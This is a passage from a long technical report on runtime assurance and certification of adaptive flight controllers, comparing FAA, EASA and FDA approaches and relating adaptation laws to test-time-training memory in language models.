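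The monitors check contracts between the levels. Each contract states what a level must guarantee and under what assumptions. If the innermost level receives valid commands, it must keep the aircraft stable and follow the commands closely enough. If it does, the guidance level must keep the aircraft on its path and away from obstacles. These contracts let engineers analyse one level at a time.

Levels can still affect each other. If the innermost level switches to a backup that responds more slowly, the guidance level may no longer get the response it was designed for, and its monitor may switch to a backup too. Schierman and colleagues called the resulting design highly complex, and in 2014 they had not yet settled the contract for mission planning. Nagarajan and colleagues regard the group's 2015 study as the most important work on runtime assurance for adaptive flight control, and credit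 it with a safety case for certification.

### Preventing crashes into the ground

The strongest evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the untrusted controller is the human pilot. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness under high acceleration, become disoriented or focus too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

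Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

The recoverable region here lies above a minimum height that depends on the aircraft's speed and direction. If a fighter is diving at 200 metres per second, 30 degrees below the horizon, a 5 g pull-up bends its path into a curve with a radius of about a kilometre, and it loses roughly 140 metres before levelling out. It loses another 100 metres for every second it first spends rolling its wings level. The computer can therefore wait until the last moment to start the recovery, but only if it has accurate data on the aircraft's performance and the terrain.

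Auto GCAS entered service with the US Air Force in late 2014 and has been on the F-35 since 2019. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it too. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin in Israel said the system had saved 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reported that Israel's F-16s would also get it. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes it was designed for.

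No other method in this field can match this record of real rescues. However, the tally leaves out needless interventions and any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a success rate. The problem is also unusually well suited to runtime assurance, because there is one hazard, which the computer can locate from a map, and one manoeuvre that nearly always works on an undamaged aircraft.

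### A taxiing aircraft and newer experiments

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and a controller used the estimate to steer. The engineers trained the network before use, so it did not learn while the aircraft taxied.

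Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional means, one from satellite navigation, one from line detection in the images, and one from measured acceleration. The system used whichever had the highest confidence. It could order the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt, depending on where the aircraft was and where it would stop. Slowing down is useful because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. An aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only about 6 metres from 5 metres per second. Slowing down also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

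To test the monitors, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, or trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer shows the monitors intervening to keep the aircraft safe in both cases, but gives no success rate or number of runs.

A taxiing aircraft can stop, but designers need some other safe outcome for aircraft in the air. In ALAADy, the German Aerospace Center's study of uncrewed cargo flights over unpopulated land, the flight is terminated if the aircraft crosses a virtual fence. This protects people on the ground but sacrifices the aircraft.

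NASA and the University of Tulsa prepared a more ambitious system for the HQ-90, an uncrewed aircraft that weighs up to 115 pounds. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe its separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings. They preferred several simple monitors to one complicated one because each simple monitor is easier to verify. But two monitors can trigger incompatible manoeuvres, such as climbing to avoid a hill and descending to avoid another aircraft. A component called the "moral compass" then selects the manoeuvre that prevents the worst consequence, prioritising human life, then the aircraft, then the mission. This component is part of the trusted system, so engineers have to verify its priorities as well.

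### Hazards that the monitor cannot sense

A monitor can respond only to what it measures. Some dangerous behaviour of learning controllers shows up in the aircraft's motion. For example, the monitor would not detect the slow parameter drift caused by a faulty sensor, but it could still switch to the backup controller when the oscillation begins and x starts to grow, even without identifying the cause. A vibration that cracks the fuselage while the pitch rate stays normal is more dangerous, because a monitor that measures only pitch rate will never switch.

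Designers can add sensors, as NASA did when it monitored estimated loads at 40 points on the F-15. They can also compare measurements that should agree, and prohibit flight in conditions that no monitor covers. These measures work for hazards that someone has foreseen. Brat and Pai ask for monitoring under "all foreseeable operating conditions", which excludes unforeseen damage.

### When the backup cannot fly the damaged aircraft

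Suppose damage halves the effect of the control surface in the example, so the plant becomes x′ = x + 0.5u. Full correction now works only while |x| is below 0.5. With checks every tenth of a second, the monitor should switch to the trusted controller at 0.40, but its threshold is still 0.81. If it waits until |x| reaches 0.81, the trusted controller can't recover the aircraft.

In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge that the original architecture may fail in this way because physical damage changes the plant it was designed for. They propose a more robust version for simultaneous software and physical failures. Designers could also calculate the region for the worst damage they want to survive and always use the lower threshold. In the example, this would halve the untrusted controller's range even when nothing is wrong.

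Recalculating the region after the damage would require a model of the damaged aircraft, which the computer would have to learn in flight. The learning would then move from the untrusted part of the system into the trusted part, where engineers have to verify it.

The main limit on using Simplex with adaptive controllers is that the guarantee covers only damage the backup can handle. If a fixed backup can fly the damaged aircraft, the adaptive controller may fly it better, but safety doesn't depend on it. If the backup can't, the adaptive controller may be the only way to save the aircraft, and switching away from it could cause the crash. Simplex is therefore better suited to the modest use that Rushby favoured, in which adaptation improves efficiency while a conventional controller enforces the limits.

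### Faults that disable both layers

The failure probabilities of two layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. Suppose an untrusted controller needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail once in a million rescues. The aircraft is then lost once in a billion hours, which is about what civil aviation requires. But if one in 1,000 of the controller's failures has a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a bad sensor or a power fault, the loss rate rises a thousandfold, to about one in a million hours.

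Brat and Pai therefore recommend that whatever makes the untrusted function fail should not also disable the monitor or the backup. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted software, that the trusted software always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. Separate computers help with all of this, and NASA used them on the F-15.

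Independence is harder to achieve with sensors. In the taxiing demonstration, the vision monitor could correct the position used by the satellite monitor, and either one could give the acceleration monitor its starting point. The network and the vision monitor also both relied on camera images. These links improve accuracy in normal use, but a misleading painted line could distort several estimates at once. More diversity does not necessarily solve the problem. According to Foo, Sha found in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) that dividing development effort among different versions can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple, dependable core matters more.

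### Switching too often

A cautious monitor takes control away when nothing is wrong. The aircraft then loses the benefit of the better controller, and pilots can come to distrust the system or switch it off. Air Combat Command requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, which is why it waits so long. In the 2017 edition of its standard, ASTM also told designers to minimise false alarms and suggested treating repeated activation in one flight as a sign that the complex function is not working properly.

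Reducing false alarms usually reduces the safety margin too, and Brat and Pai accept that a higher false-alarm rate may be tolerable when a missed alarm would have severe consequences. Faster checks and better sensors are preferable where possible, because they let the monitor wait longer without adding risk.

The system can also switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. In the example, suppose the trusted controller hands back control as soon as |x| drops below 0.81. A faulty untrusted controller that always commands u = 1 would push x over the threshold again almost at once, and control could change hands several times a second. If the trusted controller instead keeps control until |x| is below 0.3, each cycle takes at least 1.6 seconds, which stops the chattering. The untrusted controller would still be faulty, so after a few cycles it would make more sense to leave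 the trusted controller in charge for the rest of the flight.

### The jolt at handover

The two controllers will often be giving different commands when the monitor switches between them, and a sudden change can jolt the aircraft or make its structure vibrate. The trusted controller may also have accumulated error while it was not in control. Designers can keep updating its internal values so that its first command matches the current one, and can fade from one controller to the other, as NASA did over one second on the F-15.

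But a gradual handover leaves the untrusted controller partly in charge for longer. If the command in the example moves steadily from 1 to −1, with checks every 0.1 seconds, a 0.2-second handover lowers the switching threshold from 0.81 to 0.64, and a one-second handover lowers it to 0.14. A one-second handover is practical only for a plant that diverges more slowly than this one, or with a monitor that can trigger a faster handover when time is short.

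Learning complicates the return of control to the adaptive controller. While the backup is flying, the tracking error reflects the backup's commands, so an adaptive controller that keeps learning may adjust its weights to correct errors it did not cause. Engineers can freeze the weights meanwhile or reset them to earlier values. Either way, the monitor should treat the returning controller as untrusted, because the weights that led to the first switch may still be there.

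## What do regulators accept today?

Civil aviation regulators in the US and Europe accept a neural network on an aircraft only if its developers freeze it before use, and so far only for less critical functions. Neither has an agreed method for approving a controller that learns in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats such systems as a research topic, and its European counterpart proposes to keep them out of certified use. US medical regulators, by contrast, can approve some future changes to a device in advance.

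### The gaps that engineers identified

In a 2008 paper, Jacklin wrote that adaptive software lacked a certification process, tools to show that its learning is stable and converges, and measures of its performance in abnormal flight. In 2015, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT, also considered AI algorithms and pointed to the need for a complete specification. In a 2016 study for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues, at Honeywell and NASA, added that there were no test classes for learned weights.

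Most of these gaps remain:

| Gap | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No certification process for adaptive software | A draft standard for frozen networks, but none for controllers that learn in flight |
| No accepted tools to show that learning is stable and converges | Analyses of particular controllers, such as the Moon rocket's single gain, but no general method |
| No agreed measures of performance in abnormal flight | Engineers still combine pilot ratings with margins calculated for frozen weights |
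| No way to divide learned weights into classes for testing | Still open |
| No complete specification of behaviour before operation | Runtime assurance can replace part of it, if a trusted backup can fly the aircraft |

Regulators have made most progress on networks that do not change in service, which avoids the problem these studies set out to solve.

### The US position: learned and learning AI

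The main US document is the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The agency signed the first version in July 2024 and does not appear to have replaced it. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. Developers train learned AI beforehand, and the aircraft runs the version they assured without changing it. Learning AI keeps changing in service. The FAA avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because "online" might suggest an internet connection.

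Developers can still improve a learned system after release by collecting data in service, retraining the model on the ground and issuing an update. Each new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often they can update the system.

The FAA says "it is not possible to qualify each version" of a learning AI, so the safety argument has to cover the learning itself. It mentions active monitoring and recurrent certification as possible methods, and thinks new regulations may be necessary. Recurrent certification alone would check very few versions. If an airliner flew 3,000 hours a year and updated its weights 80 times a second, as NASA's F-15 did, an annual check would examine one version in 864 million. Limits or monitors would have to keep the others safe between checks.

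In its roadmap, the FAA calls assurance methods for AI that keeps learning in service "a lower priority" and expected them to stay at the earliest stage of research for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. It thought methods for highly critical learned systems, which stop learning before they enter service, might be ready in three to five years. None of the roadmap's dated research tasks is specifically about learning in service.

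The roadmap is only a plan and does not ban controllers that learn in flight. US regulations require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses, so a manufacturer could in principle apply to certify such a controller. The manufacturer would have to agree with the FAA on what evidence is sufficient, with no earlier approval to follow.

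The FAA is also cautious about using a monitor and backup controller to justify a network. One of its research questions is why the backup should not fly the aircraft all the time, if it can guarantee safety. For a learned system, a reasonable answer is that the network performs better in normal conditions. That answer is weaker for an adaptive controller, because the damage the controller is meant to handle may also cause the backup to fail.

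### What the FAA has agreed to

Even a frozen network does not fit the usual process. Engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise every neuron. 100% coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the testing was thorough.

The FAA has begun by working through individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. It involves a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Because the pilot makes the decision, the function is at level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety.

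Collins gave the FAA three kinds of evidence:

- a description of the network and the conditions in which it should operate
- details of the training data, tools and procedure
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements.

The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance and recorded the agreement in a project document called an issue paper. The network was only one part of a larger system, but the FAA did not treat that as a reason to relax the requirements.

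The project shows that existing US rules can accommodate a neural network, but it was an easy case because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion and engineers can compare the network's answers with the conventional algorithm's. A controller adapting to damage, however, acts immediately, and there may be no known correct answer to compare its output with.

US researchers are also working on more critical systems. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), for example, tests an approach called Overarching Properties on a runway alignment system. Developers have to argue that they have defined the right behaviour (intent), that the system behaves as defined (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. For a controller that learns in flight, the argument would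 have to cover every set of weights it might reach.

The FAA's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), which covers research from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, as well as more work on real-time monitoring. Researchers were still asking for a suitable certification process eighteen years after Jacklin's paper.

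### Europe's proposed rules

Before formal rules exist, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes concept papers describing what it is likely to expect from manufacturers. Issue 02, from March 2024, applies to "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" and excludes "online learning processes".

EASA also limits how critical a frozen network's function can be. It will initially accept networks trained by supervised learning, on examples with known answers, only up to level C. It will accept networks trained by unsupervised learning, on examples without answers, only at level D. These limits exclude even frozen networks from an airliner's primary flight controls, where a failure could be catastrophic.

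Developers also can't justify a lower level for the network by pointing to other parts of the system that protect against its failures. That seems to rule out the main saving from runtime assurance.

In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications in NPA 2025-07. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers have to retrain models offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. Monitoring in service can reveal that a model is getting worse, but the aircraft is not allowed to correct the model itself. EASA describes this as its position "at this stage", so it may change.

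EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act, but the Act is less strict about learning. It allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release, as long as developers reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next.

The specifications are not yet in force. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

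In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, on symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and on automation that operates with no person present. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in operation.

Adding reinforcement learning does not in itself allow a controller to learn in flight. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Developers can train a controller this way in a simulator, then freeze it before installing it.

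EASA's first AI approvals are likely to be for modest functions. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first to be a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft.

### The joint industry standard

US and European regulators usually avoid duplicate work by accepting the same industry standards, such as DO-178C for software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been preparing a standard for machine learning since 2019, to be called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

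The standard that EUROCAE's WG-114 committee is writing was still a draft in early December 2026. The committee's web page gives 31 December 2026 as the target publication date. The previous target was June 2026. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft, from August 2025, which covered only "non-adaptive ML in supervised mode", up to level C. The committee excluded online learning to limit risk while the technology is new. It also stated that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. If a model's weights change after qualification, the aircraft is running unqualified software.

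The draft process has two main stages. Developers first prepare the data, train the model and verify it. They then install it on the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as well as it did in training. A controller that learns in flight never finishes the first stage, so developers have no final model to install and check.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA would prefer more emphasis on testing the finished model than on how developers built it. It wants evidence of properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes. Learning in flight is a problem here too, because it can make these measurements out of date. In the earlier example of parameter drift, an hour of learning cuts the delay the loop can tolerate from 0.52 to 0.24 seconds.

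The committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. It plans to publish an analysis of reinforcement learning in mid-2027, but none of the documents on its list is specifically about learning in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that unless the FAA and EASA agree on a common process, manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice, and may find machine learning too expensive to use.

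### Approving changes in advance

US medical regulation offers an alternative to assessing every version separately. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

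- **A description of the changes.** The manufacturer lists what may change, and whether the change will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the test results that an update must achieve.
- **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

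If an update fails the tests, the manufacturer should not release it. The device must also stay within its intended use, so a plan could cover retraining a model to detect the same disease more accurately, but not to detect a different one.

The example plant shows how such a plan might work for a flight controller. The manufacturer could ask permission to change only the feedback gain k, within the range 2 to 5, provided that every new value tolerates a delay of at least 0.3 seconds. A retrained gain of 4 would pass because the loop would tolerate 0.34 seconds, but a gain of 5 would fail because the loop would tolerate only 0.28 seconds. The regulator would approve the range and the test once, rather than each new gain.

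The FDA's guidance covers both automatic and manual updates. But the manufacturer still has to specify the tests in advance, which is much easier for occasional retraining than for weights that change many times a second. A device that learned continuously would have to run the tests itself before using each new set of weights. The tests would also have to cover the change from one set to the next.

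In 2019 the FDA said that the AI devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms. There is still no clear public example of an authorised device with a neural network that continuously retrains itself during use.

The FDA has accepted simpler forms of adaptation, however. In 2023 it cleared the iLet, an insulin pump with a dosing algorithm that starts from the user's body weight and adapts to their glucose readings. The algorithm is closer to an adaptive controller than to a retrained neural network. The FDA allowed this adaptation even though too much insulin can kill. But blood glucose changes over minutes and hours, so the user usually has time to respond to an alarm, whereas an aircraft can go out of control in seconds.

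### The case for excluding learning in flight

Regulators still have little experience with frozen networks and have not agreed how to approve one at level A or B. A network that learns in flight has all the same problems, and its weights also change, so it makes sense to work out how to approve frozen networks first.

The flight record also supports caution. The X-15's adaptive controller prevented a recovery that might have saved the pilot, and learning caused oscillations on the F-15 and the F/A-18. In the F-15 and F/A-18 tests, expert engineers had chosen the failures and test pilots were ready to switch the learning off, advantages an airline crew would not have.

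Learning would also make it harder to find and correct faults across a fleet. When every aircraft of one type runs the same software, a software fault in one is present in all of them, and one update can fix it everywhere. If each aircraft learned separately, their controllers would gradually diverge, so a fault in one might not exist in another, and a fix that helped one might harm another.

Investigators would need to know which weights an aircraft was using when it crashed. Recording them is manageable for a small network. Saving the F-15's 23 weights as 64-bit numbers 80 times a second would take about 53 megabytes an hour. It would be harder to establish whether a different set of weights would have prevented the crash.

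The FAA also holds the designer responsible for the system's performance, and it distinguishes learned AI from learning AI partly by whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control. A designer can reasonably take responsibility for the learning rule and the limits on the weights, but would find it harder to do so for behaviour that depends on years of flights by different crews.

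### What exclusion may cost

The main objection is that certification weighs the accidents a system might cause much more heavily than those it might prevent. Suppose an adaptive controller saved an aircraft once in 10 million flight hours and caused a crash once in 100 million. It would prevent ten crashes for each one it caused, but its crash rate would still be ten times the usual limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

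These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for an adaptive controller. This seriously weakens the argument, because failures severe enough to need adaptation are rare, but a controller might do harm on any flight.

EASA accepts part of the objection. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot. According to an unsigned essay, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Proposed Issue 03 would let developers reduce the required assurance level by one if they could show a net safety benefit. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it would probably not help a primary flight controller. It also would not lift the separate exclusion of learning in operation.

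Another objection is that the exclusion is too broad. The Moon rocket's single bounded gain on each axis poses a much smaller risk than a large network in which every weight can change. A rule based on how much the learning can change, and whether engineers have verified the whole range, would separate the two better than a rule based only on whether the system learns. It's also unclear whether regulators would count a single adaptive gain as machine learning. If they didn't, its developers would have to use the conventional software process, which has the gaps Jacklin described.

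Regulators want operating experience before they approve a technology, but developers cannot get that experience in certified aircraft without approval. The FAA's solution is to start where failures would do less harm. Developers can fly experimental aircraft without the assurance required for passenger service, and the FAA suggests that level D may be enough on small drones, even for systems whose failure could cause loss of control. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", though its ban on learning in certified use would still apply.

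For airliners, the evidence so far favours excluding controllers that learn in flight. Fixed controllers coped with many of the failures that NASA tested, and the clearest benefit from learning came from one F-15 with a failure that engineers had chosen in advance. Drone trials could change this assessment if they measured how often learning saved an aircraft that a good fixed controller would have lost, and how often it caused a loss that the fixed controller would have avoided.

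## How similar are AI models that learn in use to adaptive controllers?

Some released AI models update an internal memory with almost the same equation that an adaptive controller uses to update its gains. But the stability proofs for controllers also rely on a reference model, a controlled system whose form is known, and an error that gives some indication of danger. A language model in use has none of these. Recent proofs for AI models mostly bound the size of the memory or the prediction error, and neither bound limits harmful output.

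This section mainly compares adaptive controllers with large language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or parts of words) and learn by predicting the next token.

### How a released model can change

Developers normally fix a language model's weights before release. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* notes that a deployed system is often no better on its 500th day than on its first. A system can save notes or revise its own instructions without any change to its weights. The weights themselves can change in three ways:

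| | Memory within one sequence | Updates that persist across sessions | Periodic retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A memory matrix, or the weights of some layers | Some or all of the model's weights | Any of the weights |
| Trigger | Every token or block of tokens | Feedback from conversations or tasks | The developer's decision |
| How long it lasts | Until the sequence ends | Until later learning overwrites it or someone restores an old copy | Until the next version |
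| Use | Simple memories in commercial models, larger ones in research | Mostly research | Ordinary commercial practice |

A standard language model keeps a record of every token it has read and uses the whole record to process each new one, so long documents take a lot of time and computing power. Some newer models replace most of this record with a fixed-size matrix that they update as each token arrives. Researchers call the numbers in this matrix fast weights. In the design that *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes, the fast weights reset to the same starting values before each new sequence, and the other weights stay fixed during use.

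Some commercial models already use memories of this kind. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), three quarters of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use one called Gated DeltaNet. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) describe a memory derived from it in the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Test-time training usually refers to more ambitious versions, which train a small neural network, or part of the main one, on the text as the model reads it. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) gives a language model a separate memory network that learns this way. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) instead updates existing layers in the last quarter of the model about every thousand tokens. With a context of 128,000 tokens, its model ran 2.7 times faster than a standard one and predicted text at least as well. *Nested Learning* (2025) combines a memory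 that modifies its own learning with others that update at different rates. All three are research designs.

Updates that persist across sessions are closer to what an adaptive controller does in a long flight. Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* describes a system from Princeton that trains a model on its conversations in the background while people are using it. The training signal comes from how the user or the computer responds to each action the model takes.

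Periodic retraining is much like the software updates that aviation regulators already allow, but new training can erase old skills. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem using five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. Some industrial products now offer similar features, including one from MVTec Software for image recognition in factories where conditions change (Automation World, *Deep Learning Software Upgrade*, 2026).

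A memory that resets is easier to assure than the F-15's network in one respect, since every text starts from the same weights. Testers can run the whole model, learning included, on as many texts as they like. But they can't test every text, and a text of a million tokens causes a million updates, as many as the F-15's network made in three and a half hours.

### A memory rule beside an adaptation law

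*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) sets out the update rule in a recent Qwen model. Each token supplies a key, which works like an address, and a value, which is the content to store there. For a memory with a single weight w, a key z and a value v, the rule is

e = v − a·w·z

new w = a·w + b·e·z

The product a·w·z is what the memory currently returns for that key, so e is the prediction error. The number a sets how much of the old memory to keep at each step, and b sets how much of the error to correct. Both lie between 0 and 1.

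The adaptation law with leakage was k′ = g(e·x − σk). A computer that applies it in steps of h seconds calculates

new k = (1 − gσh)·k + gh·e·x

The terms line up as follows:

| Adaptive controller | Learned memory | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate times time step, gh | Step size, b | Exact in the equation, but the model picks a new b for each token |
| Leakage per step, gσh | Forgetting per step, 1 − a | Nearly exact, though the memory decays before the computer calculates the error, and a also varies |
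| Normalisation | Scaling every key to length 1 | Close, since both stop large signals from driving the learning too fast |
| Tracking error | Prediction error | Loose |

Leakage in a controller and forgetting in a language model have different consequences, even though the terms match. A controller that forgets its gain can lose control of an unstable aircraft, as in the earlier example where leakage caused a burst. In a language model with a = 0.999, half of a stored value is gone after 693 tokens unless something renews it. If the model forgets a name from page 2, it gives a wrong answer about that page, but its memory stays stable.

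The match between the two errors is loose because a tracking error depends on how the aircraft responds, after a lag that can turn learning into instability. The memory's error involves no such lag. If nothing decays and the same key and value arrive again, the new error is

(1 − b·z²) × the old error

The error shrinks if b·z² is between 0 and 2. At 2.5, it would change sign and grow by half at every repetition. The Qwen model keeps keys at length 1 and b below 1, so the error cannot grow this way. In this respect the memory resembles an indirect controller's estimator, which issues no commands.

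The guarantee is weaker for larger memories. The rule in Titans follows the gradient of the squared prediction error, which for a one-layer memory gives the same product of error and key. But Titans adds momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and none of the adaptation laws described earlier does this. Behrouz and colleagues also found that memories with two or more layers work better, but these are harder to analyse, as two-layer controllers were.

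Tandon and colleagues warn that learning from one token at a time can easily make the gradient explode by chance, so they average the gradient across a thousand tokens. They also keep the model's attention and normalisation layers fixed, because updating them made training unstable. Like the engineers who simplified NASA's controllers, they achieved stability partly by letting less of the system learn.

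### When a model learns from its own output

A memory that only reads has no plant, the system that a controller acts on. But a model that learns from text it wrote does form a feedback loop, because its weights affect the text and the text changes the weights.

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, tested this loop with the method of Tandon and colleagues. Each model read about 8,000 tokens of a book, then generated 105 blocks of 1,024 tokens. In one condition it learned from every block it generated, and in the other it discarded those updates. The researchers periodically paused the model and measured its loss on human-written passages from later in the book. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a rise of 1 means this probability fell by a factor of about 2.7.

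| Model size (parameters) | Extra loss from learning on its own text | Typical fall in the probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.01 | 20-fold |
| 760 million | 6.00 | 400-fold |
| 3 billion | 0.40 | 1.5-fold |

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model generate the text that the learning model trained on. This removed more than 98% of the damage in the two smaller models. Learning from machine-written text was therefore mostly harmless, and the damage came from the feedback loop in which each update to the model changes the text it learns from next.

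The failure closely resembles parameter drift and bursting. The two conditions stayed close over the first 8,000 generated tokens, so it was hard to see at first. By the end, the text of the smallest model consisted almost entirely of repeated phrases, so the model was learning from a signal with very little variety. Replacing 33 of the 105 blocks with human text left only 6% of the damage when the replacements were evenly spaced, but about 60% when they were grouped into clusters. Persistent excitation likewise has to hold in every window, not just on average.

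The harm also depended on the learning rate. Luo and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, a released model with about 4 billion parameters, using Adam, a common training method. At one learning rate, the loop added 1.23 to the loss. At a tenth of that rate, they found no clear harm, and the model still got most of the benefit of learning from human text. A longer run might have shown harm at the lower rate too, as slow drift in a controller can take hours to matter.

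These models are small by commercial standards, and the damage did not rise or fall steadily with size, so the figures can't be used to predict what would happen in a much larger model. The models also generated output without new input for most of the run, whereas an assistant in use regularly receives text from people and tools. But the experiment shows that a stable update rule can become unstable once the model influences its own training data.

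### Do the assumptions of the stability proofs hold?

The proofs for adaptive controllers assume that the computer can measure the whole state of the plant. A model's memory meets a version of this assumption better than an aircraft does, because software can read every weight exactly without a sensor. But the state that matters for safety is the state of whatever the system acts on, and nobody can measure all of it. For an assistant, that state includes what the user believes and intends to do, and for an agent it includes the condition of every computer it can reach.

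A controller's designers choose the reference model that sets its target. The target for a language model's memory is whatever text arrives. Learning to predict that text is useful if it is an accurate manual and may be harmful if it is a fraudulent email, but the update rule is the same for both. User feedback better reflects what people want, but users can reward flattery or a confident wrong answer. In a few designs, the model generates its own targets.

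The third, less formal assumption is that a large error means danger. Tracking error was an imperfect guide to danger on the F/A-18, and prediction error is a worse one. Luo and colleagues compared two copies of a model that had been learning from its own text, one with a single further update and one without it. On average, the update lowered the loss on the text it came from by 0.035 and raised the loss on the next human-written passage by 0.038. Such an update counts as progress under the learning rule, even though it made the model worse at its basic task of predicting text, quite apart from any effect on safety.

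NASA's controllers learned between 2 and 23 numbers. One memory matrix with keys and values of 128 numbers each has 16,384 entries, and a model has many such matrices. Test-time training methods that update whole layers change millions of weights. No number in a memory this size is as easy to interpret as one of the F/A-18's gains. Determining so many weights also takes far more varied input.

The last assumption is that the plant has a known form. Engineers know the equations of an isolated linear memory completely, which is not true of any aircraft. They have no comparable equations for how a person responds to advice or how a website responds to an agent.

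So most of the assumptions that can be stated mathematically hold for the memory alone but fail when the people and computers around it are included, which is why researchers have proved results mainly about the memory.

### What the new proofs bound

*PRISM* (2026) proves the simplest result, which covers a single step of the rule. If the step size is between 0 and 1 and keys have length at most 1, the part of the update that acts on the old memory can shrink that memory or leave it unchanged, but never magnify it.

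That does not limit what new information adds. Suppose two keys point one degree apart, and the values to store for them are 1 and −1. A memory can return both values correctly only if its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about 115, and repeating the two pairs enough times would bring it to that size.

Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, bound the size itself for a related rule. If the memory starts empty and the steps are small enough, then at every step

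average of (memory size)² ≤ 4 × average of (target)² / λ

λ measures how much the inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. It must be greater than zero, which is a statistical form of persistent excitation. In the example with two nearly identical inputs, λ is only 0.000076. The long-run version of the bound, which drops the factor of 4, gives a size of 115, exactly the size the memory needs. The theorem is correct, but a bounded memory can still be large when inputs are alike. The theorem also assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and successive words in a document are not independent.

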